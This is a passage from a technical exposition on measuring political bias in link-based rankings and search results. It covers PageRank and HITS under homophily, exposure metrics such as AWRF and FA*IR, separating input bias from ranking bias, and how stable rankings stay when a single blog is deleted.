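Espín-Noboa and colleagues (2022), whose set-up Stoica and colleagues describe as similar to their own, grew networks with directed links and a separate homophily setting for each group. They ranked the nodes by PageRank and by Who-to-Follow, an algorithm Twitter used to suggest accounts. Under both algorithms, how the majority linked mattered most. The minority's share of the top ranks fell below its share of the network when the majority preferred linking to its own group, matched it when the majority had no preference, and exceeded it when the majority preferred linking to the minority. In the first case, the minority could recover some visibility by making more links or by linking more to itself. In the two-group formula, too, a higher a always raises a group's share if b stays the same.

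Stoica and colleagues compared PageRank with HITS. In their model, each new site picks an existing site with probability proportional to its number of links. If that site belongs to the other group, the new site links to it only with probability ρ and otherwise picks again. A low ρ therefore means strong homophily, whereas a low h means the opposite. They grew networks of 1,000 nodes, with 30% of the nodes in the minority and six links made by each node. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and recorded the minority's average share at every depth of the ranking.

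For most of the list, PageRank gave the minority about the same share as a ranking by links, and it gave them a higher share among the very top nodes. The HITS results depended heavily on homophily. At ρ = 0.3 and 0.5, HITS stayed close to the ranking by links, in which the minority nearly disappeared towards the top. At ρ = 0.1, the ranking by links became fairer and HITS became less fair, giving the minority under 20% of the top tenth.

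Stoica and colleagues explain why with an approximate calculation. A site's authority score is roughly its number of incoming links times a factor shared by its whole group, and the majority's factor is larger. A majority site tends to share its hubs with other majority sites, including the most popular ones, and each round of HITS passes score between sites that share hubs. A majority site therefore gets more authority, on average, than a minority site with the same number of incoming links, and the gap widens as homophily grows. So the tightly knit community effect, which earlier researchers had mostly tied to groups with no links between them, also appears by degrees in connected networks.

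They then ranked three real networks:

| Network | Minority | Homophily | Which group had more of the best-linked nodes | Effect of HITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations between physics papers | smaller subfield, 32% | high | majority | strongly increased the majority's lead |
| Citations between computer scientists | women, 22% | low | majority | slightly increased the majority's lead |
| Likes and comments on Instagram | men, 46% | moderate | minority | increased the minority's lead |

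The Instagram result is the most useful for politics. HITS favoured the smaller group there because it already led in links. PageRank was less predictable than in the simulations. Among the computer scientists, it reproduced the bias in the links. In the other two networks, it kept each group near its share of the network for most of the list but took on some of the bias at the very top, where the minority had done better in the simulations. Stoica and colleagues suspect this is because the number of links each node makes was constant in the simulations but varies in real data. Their finding that PageRank mostly follows the links is about positions in a ranking. A group's total score can be further from its share of links, as in the second case above.

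HITS can be partly repaired. Stoica and colleagues tested a version that adds restarts and divides each site's score among its links. In the simulations, its ranking followed the number of incoming links. Among the computer scientists, it did better than a ranking by incoming links, raising women's share of the top tenth from about 16% to 21%, close to their share of the network.

Later theoretical work shows that the direction of links matters at the top of the ranking. Borgs, Henning and colleagues (2026), in *Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs*, proved that in undirected growth models, the number of sites at high PageRank scores can fall faster for one group than for the other as the score rises. The smaller group may then be almost absent from the highest scores. Earlier work had shown that in the directed version, where new sites link only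 to older ones, the numbers fall at the same rate for both groups. This is consistent with the gain that Stoica and colleagues saw among the top nodes.

Borgs and colleagues also conjecture that a minority's total PageRank share is below its network share under homophily and above it under heterophily. They state this only for readers who restart very often, which excludes the usual restart probability γ of 0.15, where the reader follows links 85% of the time.

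### When neither side is a minority

In all these models except the one with separate homophily settings, a group loses visibility because it is small. Two political sides are often close to equal in number, and then this effect nearly disappears. In Karimi and colleagues' model at h = 0.8, a side with 48% of the sites ends up with 47.6% of the link ends. Stoica and colleagues likewise found no bias in links, PageRank or HITS when the groups were equal. If the liberal blogs' 33% share of PageRank is correct, it must therefore come from something other than their number, and unequal cross-linking is the obvious candidate.

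The result for equal groups is also an average over 1,000 simulated networks, and for HITS that average may hide large imbalances in individual networks. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 25 and 24, a tiny difference in structure gave one side all the authority. If chance gives the left such an edge in half of the simulated networks and the right in the other half, the average is even, although hardly any single network is. An auditor has only one network to examine, and HITS may strongly favour one side in it even though the rules of growth favoured neither.

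The models also give every member of a group the same linking habits. Real political groups contain clusters, such as the liberal blogs whose overlapping blogrolls probably put the left ahead under HITS. A model with one value of h per group can produce such a cluster only by chance.

The simulations also simplify how links change over time. Each new site links once, to older sites, and its links never change. Real bloggers can add or delete links at any time, and a new campaign site can collect hundreds of links within weeks. This difference matters most for the predicted gain at the top of directed networks, because the proof relies on links always pointing from newer sites to older ones.

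In a simulation, r is known because the researcher assigns every node to a group before any links exist, but for political sites it depends on which sites are listed and how they are labeled. An auditor can measure a and b in a crawl and put them into the two-group formula, but should try several plausible values of r. At a = 0.84 and b = 0.04, raising r from 0.48 to 0.51 increases the left's predicted PageRank share by 1.4 percentage points. The baseline rises by three points, so the left's representation ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.68.

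## Political search results: measuring exposure in a ranked list

Search engine users see an ordered page of results, not the scores behind it. To find out which side does better on that page, an auditor has to decide how much more weight to give the first result than the tenth. Using real political searches, Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) showed in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* that this decision can change which side appears to be ahead.

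### Scoring domains by who shares them

Sapiezynski and colleagues took the first pages of results for 1,443 queries and political scores for 19,022 web domains from an earlier study, *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018). After Donald Trump's inauguration, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues recruited 187 people to install a browser extension that saved their Google results.

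The scores are based on a large panel of Twitter users who were registered voters. If R is the fraction of registered Republicans who shared a link to a domain, and D the fraction of registered Democrats, then

score = (R − D) / (R + D)

A domain's score ranges from −1, if only Democrats shared it, to +1, if only Republicans did. For example, blacklivesmatter.com scores −0.94, Wikipedia −0.22, youtube.com 0.13 and catholics4trump.com 0.98. YouTube's score means Republicans were about 1.3 times as likely as Democrats to share a link to the site. The published scores leave out domains with fewer than 50 shares.

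These scores describe a domain's audience, which is only a proxy for a page's content. Every YouTube video gets 0.13, whoever made it, and a dry government page counts as left-leaning if Democrats share its site more than Republicans do. If a domain appears several times on one results page, as healthcare.gov does for "obamacare continue", its score counts each time.

### "obamacare continue"

Sapiezynski and colleagues multiplied each result's score by the share of attention they assumed its place receives, and added up the products. A positive total means that the page leans conservative. They assumed that attention falls by the same percentage at every step down the list, so the weight of place r is

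w(r) = λ(1 − λ)^(r − 1)

rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. With λ near 0, readers look at all results almost equally, and with λ = 0.5 each place gets half the attention of the one above.

With a flat curve, the results for "obamacare continue" lean conservative because three of them come from highly conservative domains. But three of the first four results, including the top one, lean liberal, so with a steep curve the same page leans liberal. The results for "medicare reform" shift in the opposite direction because almost all of them lean liberal, but the top one comes from a strongly conservative outlet. "Financial regulation" is close to neutral under every curve because most of its results are apolitical.

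An invented list of ten results, with the same pattern as those for "obamacare continue", shows how the average score can change sign depending on how attention is distributed. The results in places 1, 2 and 4 score −0.3, those in places 3, 6 and 8 score +0.6, and the other four score 0. If every place gets equal attention, the average is +0.09. If attention halves at each place, the weighted average is −0.16. The sign changes when attention falls by about 20% per place.

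Sapiezynski and colleagues chose these three queries to illustrate their method and state that the work is not an audit of Google. The examples therefore show that a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens.

### How steeply attention falls

Many fairness measures use the weight 1/log2(1 + rank), which comes from a standard measure of search quality. Sapiezynski and colleagues object that it falls too slowly with rank. In a list of 1,000 results, the last ten together would get as much attention as the first. The weight also has no adjustable parameter, so it implies that people read every website in the same way.

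A list of ten search results might have five liberal sites on top and five conservative sites below, taken from a network in which 51% of sites are liberal. Each side's share of exposure is the sum of the weights of its positions divided by the sum of all ten weights.

| Assumed attention | First place gets | Tenth place gets | Liberals' share of exposure | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
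| Equal | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.98 |
| 1/log2(1 + rank) | 22% | 6% | 65% | 1.27 |
| Falls 30% per place | 31% | 1% | 86% | 1.68 |
| Halves at each place | 50% | 0.1% | 97% | 1.90 |

Liberals have 50% of the top ten places in every row, so the same top-ten count can occur with almost any balance of exposure. Among the 2004 blogs, PageRank gave liberals four of the top ten places. Their share of exposure under logarithmic weights could be anywhere from 27% to 56%, depending on which four places they held. The choice of attention curve matters much less for the HITS list, where the only conservative blog is sixth. Liberals have 92% of that list's exposure under logarithmic weights and 98% if attention halves with each rank.

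Sapiezynski and colleagues cite estimates that Google's first result gets about 30% of all clicks, which is closest to the third row. But clicks are an imperfect measure of attention, since people also read results they don't click on. The companies that hold click data rarely share it, and eye-tracking studies are expensive. Attention also depends on layout. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that exposure measures need a model of how people browse the layout in question, and *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items that stand out visually draw more attention than their position predicts. Attention on a results page with a large news box at the top may not follow any smooth curve.

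Sapiezynski and colleagues' solution, the Viable-Λ test, is to look for an attention curve that would make the list fair and then check whether people plausibly read that way. The auditor sets a tolerance, such as one standard error around the baseline. For the list of ten and a baseline of 51%, one standard error is 16 percentage points, so liberal exposure may be at most 67%. To stay within that limit, attention must fall by no more than about 13% per place, which gives the first result at most 17% of all attention. If the first result on the real site gets 30%, the list fails.

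However, this standard error is for a plain proportion, in which all ten results count equally. When attention is concentrated at the top, exposure depends mostly on the first few results, so it varies more by chance. If attention falls by 30% per place, exposure varies about as much as a plain proportion of five results, and its standard error is 22 points instead of 16. The liberals' 86% is then 1.6 standard errors above the baseline rather than 2.2. With a tolerance of two standard errors, the correction changes the verdict from unfair to fair.

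An auditor can also avoid choosing a curve by reporting the average lean at each rank separately. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025) did this for the first ten results of several search engines. It found no consistent pattern by rank for queries about LGBTIQ+ topics, but some patterns for queries about individual people.

### Measures based on the first k places

The simplest way to take order into account is to compute the top-k share for every k. In the example, the liberals' share is 100% for k = 1 to 5, then 83%, 71%, 63%, 56% and 50% as k goes from 6 to 10. This shows the whole pattern without any assumption about attention. But anyone who wants a single figure can choose the k that suits their argument, and the shares at small k are based on very few sites.

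Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, combined the shares into one score. Let a(i) be a group's share of the first i places and s its share of all N sites. Their normalised discounted difference is

rND = (1/Z) × Σ |a(i) − s| / log2(i), for i = 10, 20, 30, … up to N

Z is the largest value the sum could take, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is as unfair as possible. A variant called rKL replaces the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Another, rRD, compares ratios of the group's sites to all other sites. Yang and Stoyanovich found that rRD gives meaningless results when the group is a majority, so it would not work for the liberal blogs.

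Because the first cut-off is at ten, these scores do not depend on the order within the top ten. The example list has a(10) = 0.50, one point from the network share, and this value would be the same if all five conservatives were at the top. The scores also depend heavily on the formula. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked criminal defendants by predicted reoffending and, separately, by number of earlier arrests, then measured how fair each ranking was by race. The arrest ranking was about half as unfair as the reoffending ranking by rND (0.23 against 0.44), but about a quarter as unfair by rKL (0.04 against 0.17).

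Using a cut-off at every place solves the first problem. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes LinkedIn's version, which does this, but warns of another weakness. If men and women should each have half the places, the score is the same whichever group is under-represented. A political audit should therefore always report which side is under-represented as well as the score.

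The same applies to attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), the name that *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) gave to the measure of Sapiezynski and colleagues. It compares each group's share of exposure with a target distribution. The organisers of a research competition on fair search adopted it, as *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) reports, in the form

AWRF = 1 − (Jensen–Shannon divergence between exposure and target)

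The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms. For the example list and an even target, AWRF is 0.98 under logarithmic weights and 0.76 if attention halves at each rank. Liberals have almost twice the exposure of conservatives under logarithmic weights, yet the score of 0.98 looks nearly perfect. If the target is 90% for one group and 10% for the other, and the smaller group gets no exposure, AWRF is still 0.948. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) uses the same figure in a proof that AWRF lacks two desirable properties, one of them a form of sensitivity.

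Researchers still use AWRF. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) uses it to compare language models that reason before reordering search results with those that do not. Like the competition, it multiplies AWRF by a relevance score. An auditor of political balance should look at the two factors separately, since high relevance can offset lopsided exposure in the combined score.

### The FA\*IR test

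Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) took a different approach in *FA\*IR*, which gives a pass or a fail instead of a score. The auditor chooses a minimum proportion p for a group and a significance level α. If the group has x of the first k places, the list passes at k when

P(X ≤ x) > α, where X is the number of successes in k independent draws with probability p

The list must pass the test at every k. For p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the group needs at least one site in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. The example list passes for liberals but fails for conservatives at the fourth place, because none of the first four sites is conservative. If fair coin tosses filled the places, that would happen only 6% of the time, which is below α.

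Testing at every place makes false alarms more common. With these minimums, about 13% of lists of ten generated by fair coin tosses would fail somewhere, more than the intended 10%. Zehlike and colleagues therefore compute a lower significance level for each test. With p = 0.5, it is 0.021 for a list of 100 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. For a list of ten, the false-alarm rate falls to 7.5% if the test requires at least one conservative site in the first five places, two in the first eight and three in the first ten. The example list fails this version too, because its first conservative site is sixth.

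The test only detects under-representation of the chosen group, so a political auditor has to run it once for each side and adjust for the extra test. Sapiezynski and colleagues note that it also does not distinguish between two rankings that both meet the minimums, even if one gives the group far more attention.

### Exposure and merit

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, allow for systems that show different orders to different users. If P(i, j) is the probability that item i appears in place j, and v(j) is the attention that place receives, then

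Exposure(i) = Σ P(i, j) × v(j), summed over all places j

A group's exposure is the average exposure of its members. The simplest fairness rule requires both groups to have the same average. In the example list, the averages under logarithmic weights are 0.59 for liberals and 0.32 for conservatives. If the averages include every site in the network, with those off the page counted as zero, the rule requires each side's share of exposure to equal its share of the network.

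This rule ignores how useful the sites are to the person searching, so Singh and Joachims also define a rule in which each group's average exposure is proportional to its average relevance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the same criticism of exposure in general, which depends on group membership and not on people's actual skill.

Singh and Joachims give an example with six job applicants, three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. They write that the women then get 30% less exposure, but this seems to be the absolute difference between the average exposures, 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. In relative terms the women get 45% less exposure, because of a difference in average relevance of 0.03.

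In a similar example, a mix of orders that gave both groups equal exposure lowered the measured quality of the ranking by only 0.4%. But if the women's relevance were close to zero, equal exposure would still require the same mix, which would make the ranking much worse for employers.

Relevance is hard to define for political sites. Under the proportional rule, the five liberal sites in the example would deserve their exposure if they were 1.85 times as relevant as the conservative ones. An auditor can't check this with the search engine's own relevance scores, because those scores may contain the bias being audited, so auditors often use outside targets instead. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares search results from before elections with an even split and with external benchmarks, and draws on polls and election results.

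### Adding up many rankings

No single list can give equal attention to ten equally good sites, since one of them has to be last. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore add up attention over a series of rankings. If A(i) is the total attention that site i received and R(i) its total relevance, both on the same scale, then

unfairness = Σ |A(i) − R(i)|, summed over all sites

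Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention for lists that must be in some order even though nobody should have an advantage, such as election candidates on an information website. This amounts to giving everyone the same relevance.

A search engine could show the example list to half of its users and the exact reverse to the other half. Each side would then have 50% of all exposure. But if attention halves at each place, the first and last sites would each average 25% of the attention, while the two in the middle would each get just over 2%. The formula measures this inequality because it compares individual sites, but it misses the fact that every user saw a one-sided page. Adding up exposure across queries can hide even more one-sidedness, since a conservative lean for "obamacare continue" could cancel a liberal lean for "medicare reform", although different people may search for each.

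Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, separate inequality between groups from inequality within them. They use the Generalized Entropy Index, a family of inequality measures from economics. It has a parameter, also called α, that sets whether the index reacts more to sites with very little exposure or to those with a great deal. With α = 2, the index is

½ × [average of (e/μ)² − 1]

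where e is a site's exposure and μ the average over all sites. To get the part between groups, one replaces each site's exposure with its group's average. In the example list under logarithmic weights, the total is 0.104 and the part between the two sides is 0.044, or 43%. Even in a list with every liberal above every conservative, most of the inequality is therefore among sites on the same side.

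Li and colleagues compared recommendation methods on three datasets, none of which they treated as political, and found that the methods' order from fairest to least fair often changed with α. An auditor comparing PageRank with HITS on this index should therefore try several values of α.

### Bias in the input and bias added by ranking

All these measures describe the list as it is. They do not show whether the ranking caused the imbalance or the available material was already one-sided. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, separated the two for political searches on Twitter. They scored each tweet by its author's politics, from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic), so the signs are the reverse of those in the Google data. For a query with n matching tweets:

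- input bias is the average score of all n tweets;
- B(i) is the average score of the first i results;
- output bias is the average of B(1), B(2), … up to B(r), for a list of r results;
- ranking bias is output bias minus input bias.

Output bias therefore includes an assumption about how attention falls with rank. In a list of ten, the first result gets 29% of the weight and the tenth gets 1%. If liberal sites score +1 and conservative sites −1, the example list has an output bias of 0.65. With evenly split input, all of this is ranking bias. If 80% of the relevant sites were liberal, the input bias would be 0.60 and the ranking bias only 0.05.

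Kulshrestha and colleagues ran 25 queries every ten minutes for a week in December 2015, during the US presidential primaries. They compared the top 20 results with more than 8.2 million tweets that contained the search terms.

| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
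| Chris Christie | 0.27 | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Lindsey Graham | 0.07 | −0.52 | −0.45 |

Most of the Democratic lean in the results for Sanders was already in the tweets. For Christie and Graham, both Republicans, the tweets leaned Democratic but the top results leaned Republican. On average, the ranking moved results towards the candidate's own party, by 0.14 for Democrats and 0.18 for Republicans. But it moved Trump's results further towards the Democrats.

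Twitter's ranking can show a large bias even if its engineers favored neither party. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the same tweets by number of retweets alone, they got similar figures, −0.40 for Christie and −0.45 for Graham, because Republicans' tweets about these candidates were more popular. For websites, the equivalent check is to compare PageRank with a plain count of incoming links.

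Scoring by author also has drawbacks. Many of the tweets by Democrats about Trump mocked him, so a "Democratic" result was often an attack on a Republican. The labels were also less reliable for tweets without a strong slant.

The method requires access to the input. Twitter provided a stream of matching tweets, but nobody outside Google can see all the pages it considered for a query. For a link-based ranking of a known set of blogs, the input is the whole set. If liberal blogs score +1 and conservative blogs −1, the input bias is twice the liberal share of the network, minus 1, or 0.02 for the 2004 blogs. The HITS top ten has an output bias of 0.87, so nearly all of its lean came from the links, the algorithm or both, rather than from the set of blogs.

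### What a list of ten can prove

The earlier comparison of the 2004 top tens with coin tosses was a rough binomial test, which treats each place as an independent draw. If 51% of sites are liberal, the probability of exactly x liberals in ten places is

P(x) = C(10, x) × 0.51^x × 0.49^(10 − x)

where C(10, x) is the number of ways to choose x places out of ten.

| Liberals in the top ten | Probability |
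|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 0.048 |
| 4 or fewer | 0.35 |
| 9 or more | 0.013 |

The 0.35 for PageRank's four liberals does not show that PageRank was neutral, because the test would probably miss a moderate lean. If a ranking gave liberals only a 40% chance at each place, an auditor would see two or fewer liberals, the result needed for significance at the usual 5% level, only 17% of the time. The same share is stronger evidence in a longer list, since 40 or fewer liberals in the top 100 has a probability of about 0.02 under a neutral ranking.

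The nine liberals under HITS look much less like chance, but 0.013 overstates the evidence. An auditor with no prior expectation about the direction would have found nine conservatives just as striking, and counting both possibilities gives a probability of 0.022. An auditor who checks four rankings and reports the most lopsided has up to a 9% chance of finding such a split in at least one of them.

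Assuming that the ten places are independent is a bigger problem. Blogs on the same side tend to share the hubs that link to them, so whatever raises one in the ranking tends to raise the others. If the ten places were really five pairs, and each pair went to one side as a unit, the probability of nine or more liberals would be 0.51⁵, or 0.035. With two blocks of five, it would be 0.26. HITS can come close to filling all ten places with a single draw, as in the earlier network, where eigenvalues of 25 and 24 gave one side all the authority. The probability that a given side fills the top ten would then be about one half.

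The FA\*IR test has the same weakness because Zehlike and colleagues also calibrate it with independent draws. Permutation tests, which shuffle the political labels among the sites, do not need the binomial formula, but a simple shuffle also does not account for linked blogs tending to share a side.

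## Deleting one blog: a test of stability

A ranking computed from one crawl depends on which sites were online that day. If the closure of a single blog would noticeably change the political balance at the top, a lean found in that crawl is weak evidence of a lasting one. An auditor can check this by making a small change to the network, called a perturbation, and measuring how far the ranking moves. Xie and colleagues built a visual tool for such checks that works with any link-based ranking, including PageRank and HITS. They suggested that blog managers and social scientists use it with a ranking's developers to make sure the results are fair and stable.

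### The sensitivity index

The tool first ranks the full network. It then removes one site with all its links, runs the ranking again, and compares each remaining site's new position with its old one. The sum of these changes is the sensitivity index of the deleted site v:

s(v) = Σ |old(i) − new(i)|, summed over all remaining sites i

The tool then puts the site back, removes the next one, and continues until every site has an index. It also splits each index by group and direction. For political blogs this gives four sums: the places liberal blogs gain, the places they lose, and the same two sums for conservative blogs.

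The four-site network from the first section is small enough to run this test by hand. A and B are left-leaning, C and D are right-leaning, and PageRank orders them D, C, A, B.

| Deleted site | New order | Left gains | Left loses | Right gains | Right loses | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | D, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | A, then B and D tied | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
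| D | C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Deleting C has the largest effect. D loses its only incoming link and drops from first place to a tie for last, which produces the half places. The index of 3 for D is misleading, though, because C, A and B stay in the same order and each moves up only one place.

In a large network this artefact can dominate the index. Xie and colleagues ranked 464 Reddit forums by PageRank, then deleted the 22nd-ranked forum, r/CalgaryFlames, which is about an ice hockey team. After the deletion, 395 forums rose and 31 fell. But 442 forums had ranked below r/CalgaryFlames, and all of them would have risen by one place if the deletion had had no other effect. Xie and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the many small rises. An auditor can avoid this by removing the deleted site from the old ranking and renumbering the remaining sites before comparing the two rankings.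 In the four-site network, the index for D is then 0, and the index for C is 3 instead of 5.

The index also gives the same weight to a fall from 1st place to 11th as to a fall from 301st to 311th, although hardly any reader would notice the second. The tool therefore also shows each group's share of the top k before and after the deletion. For a political audit, these shares are more useful than the index.

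### Removing liberaloasis.com

Xie and colleagues ran HITS on a reduced network of the 2004 blogs, with 397 blogs and 12,365 links. When they deleted liberaloasis.com, a liberal blog outside the top ten, 368 of the other 396 blogs changed position. Of these, 232 rose, by up to 16 places, and 136 fell, by up to 30. Most of the changes were between 50th and 150th place. The liberal share of the top 100 fell from 82% to 77%.

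The figure of 368 overstates the disruption because it includes blogs that only moved up to fill the gap. The change in the top 100 is more reliable. If liberaloasis.com was in the top 100, removing it took one place from the liberals and moved the 101st blog into the top 100. With no other change, the liberal share would have been 81% or 82%, depending on that blog's side. So at least four points of the five-point change came from reordering among the other blogs.

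The reason is probably the blog's role as a hub. In Perra and Fortunato's lists for the full network, liberaloasis.com has the third-highest hub score and the sixth-highest number of outgoing links, but it is not among the top ten authorities. HITS does not divide a hub's score among its links, so every site that liberaloasis.com linked to loses the same large amount when the blog is deleted. Xie and colleagues found that the deletion directly affected most of the liberal blogs, while many of the conservative blogs had no link from liberaloasis.com and rose as liberal blogs fell below them. Three liberal blogs, all ranked 200th or lower before the deletion, fell especially far. Blogs ranked that low probably had few other strong hubs linking to them.

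PageRank would react much less to the loss of such a blog because it divides a blog's score among its outgoing links. A blog with an average PageRank and 150 outgoing links passes only about 0.6% of an average score to each site it links to. Xie and colleagues do not report running PageRank on the blogs to confirm this.

The fall of five points is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical deletion, because Xie and colleagues picked liberaloasis.com from near the top of their list sorted by sensitivity index. Even after the deletion, liberal blogs still led with 77 of the top 100 places.

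### Is 82% too many?

Xie and colleagues do not report how many of the 397 blogs were liberal, so the 82% liberal share of the top 100 does not establish over-representation. If liberals also made up 82% of the 397, their share of the top 100 would be exactly proportional. The 51% liberal share of all 1,490 blogs cannot replace the missing figure, because Xie and colleagues dropped every blog with fewer than 30 links, which removed most of them. *Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension* (2025) counts each blog's connections in the linked part of the network, ignoring the direction of links, and finds a median of 13. Only about a quarter of those blogs have 36 or more.

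A neutral 82% would require about 326 liberal and 71 conservative blogs, which the number of links that survived the cut makes very unlikely. Adamic and Glance's averages imply that about 9,000 of the roughly 19,000 links in the full network run from one conservative blog to another. The cut kept 65% of all links. At that rate, about 5,800 links between conservative blogs would remain, but 71 blogs can have at most 71 × 70 = 4,970 links among themselves.

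The cut may have removed more conservative links than liberal ones. But even if it removed no links between liberal blogs and no cross-links, the 71 conservative blogs would still need about 2,300 links among themselves, or 46% of those possible. The reduced network as a whole has only 8% of its possible links.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the missing number, the liberal share of the blogs. If the cut kept 65% of each side's internal links, and the remaining blogs on both sides link to their own side equally densely, then about 195 of the 397 blogs are liberal, or 49%. The liberal share is 58% if conservative blogs are twice as densely linked as liberal ones, and 41% if liberal blogs are twice as densely linked as conservative ones. The liberals' representation ratio in the top 100 is therefore between 1.4 and 2.0, with a central estimate of 1.7. After the deletion, the central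 estimate is 1.6.

An auditor could count the liberal blogs exactly using only public data. The UF Sparse Matrix Collection, an online library of matrices, has the links and political labels of all 1,490 blogs. The auditor would add up each blog's incoming and outgoing links, keep the blogs with a total of at least 30, confirm that 397 blogs and 12,365 links remain, and count the blogs labeled liberal. The auditor could then rank the same 397 blogs by incoming links to see how much of the over-representation comes from HITS itself.

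### How far the scores can move

Deleting sites one at a time shows what happens in one network. Ng, Zheng and Jordan (2001), in *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability*, instead proved limits on how far PageRank and HITS scores can move in any network. For PageRank, suppose that some pages change their outgoing links in any way, and that these pages had a combined PageRank of P before the change. Then

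Σ |new p(i) − old p(i)| ≤ 2P/γ

The restart probability γ appears here because the changes affect the imaginary reader's path only from a visit to a changed page until the next restart. Gains and losses in PageRank cancel out, so a political side's share can change by at most half the total change, or P/γ. At γ = 0.15, this limit is 6.7 times P. In a network of 1,490 blogs, a blog with the average score can shift a side's share by at most 0.45 percentage points, however many of its links it changes.

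Deleting a blog also removes the links that point to it. The same reasoning can cover these links, because each linking site sends only part of its score to the deleted blog. The limit for removing all links in both directions is then (2 − γ)/γ, or 12.3, times the blog's own PageRank. That is about 0.8 points for an average blog. For a site with more than 8% of all PageRank, the limit exceeds 100 points and is useless.

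Even if scores can change only a tiny amount, sites can move a long way in a ranking, because many in the lower part have almost the same score. In a Facebook network of 734 users ranked by PageRank, Xie and colleagues deleted the user in 312th place, and 644 others changed position. Users ranked below moving up to fill the gap account for at most 422 of these changes. Yet the deletion did not noticeably change the balance between men and women in the ranking.

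HITS has no restart to limit the damage. Its stability depends on the eigengap δ, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of AᵀA, the matrix that counts how many sites link to each pair of sites. Let d be the largest number of outgoing links on any page. Adding or deleting k links on one page changes AᵀA by at most

c = k + 2√(dk)

Ng, Zheng and Jordan's result, slightly rearranged, is that the authority scores then move by a distance of at most

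4c / (δ − √2 × c)

as long as the denominator is positive. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, for scores whose squares add up to 1. If d is 100 and a page changes 10 links, c is 73. With an eigengap of 1,000 the scores move by at most 0.33. With an eigengap of 200 the formula gives 3.0, which guarantees nothing, because two such sets of scores can never be more than 1.41 apart.

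A small eigengap can also make the ranking itself unstable, not just weaken the proof. Ng, Zheng and Jordan showed that a change to the matrix of about the size of the gap can completely change the principal eigenvector. In the earlier network with eigenvalues of 25 and 24, deleting one liberal hub lowers the left's eigenvalue to 20 and gives all the authority to the right.

When each of the two largest eigenvalues of AᵀA belongs mainly to one political side, the gap between them (the eigengap) indicates how secure the leading side's advantage is. An auditor of HITS should calculate this gap before deleting any blogs, since it takes only one calculation. For the full blog network, the UF Sparse Matrix Collection lists the largest singular value of the link matrix A as 56.4, which makes the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA about 3,180, its square. The collection also provides a file of all the singular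 values, so the auditor only has to square the second largest and subtract the result from 3,180.

Changing the algorithm can reduce the problem. *Stable algorithms for link analysis*, a companion paper by Ng, Zheng and Jordan, presents two alternatives based on the same theory. Randomized HITS adds restarts like those in PageRank. Subspace HITS combines several eigenvectors, so its scores depend less on which of two nearly equal eigenvalues is larger.

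### AURORA: which links matter most

Removing sites one at a time can miss groups of sites that have a large effect only when removed together, but trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. In a network of the 77 characters in *Les Misérables*, there are almost 20 million ways to choose five. *AURORA* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an exhaustive search for the five most influential elements of that network would take more than a day.

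The method uses calculus to estimate influence. It summarises the ranking in one number, f, such as the sum of the squared scores. A link's influence is the rate at which f changes as the link becomes slightly stronger or weaker, and a site's influence is the sum of the influences of all links to and from it. The method picks the most influential site, removes its links, recomputes the scores, and repeats until it has picked k sites. It can do the same with individual links.

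Influence often follows rank, but not always. In a network of US air traffic, the seven most influential airports were the top seven by PageRank, except that Charlotte replaced San Francisco. Kang and colleagues explain that many regional airports depend on Charlotte, whereas airports near San Francisco would still be connected without it, through Los Angeles and San Jose.

The sum of squared scores has no political meaning, so an auditor needs a different f. *Graph Ranking Auditing*, a longer version of the work by Wang, Kang and colleagues, also allows f to be a weighted sum of the scores. If left-leaning sites have weight 1 and all others have weight 0, f is the left's share of PageRank.

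The influence of a link then has a simple interpretation. Let V(i) be the average number of visits that the imaginary reader makes to left-leaning sites from site i until the next restart, counting i itself. (A jump out of a site without outgoing links does not count as a restart.) If site j changes its links, then

change in the left's share ≈ (1 − γ) × p(j) × (new average V − old average V)

Each average is over the sites that j links to. The formula is exact if p(j) is j's PageRank after the change.

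In the four-site network, B links to A, where V is 2.20, and to C, where V is 1.41. The average is 1.80, and deleting the link to A would reduce it by 0.39, to 1.41. B's PageRank is 0.120, so the deletion should lower the left's share by 0.85 × 0.120 × 0.39, or 4.0 percentage points. Recomputing PageRank gives a fall of 4.2 points, from 29.2% to 25.0%.

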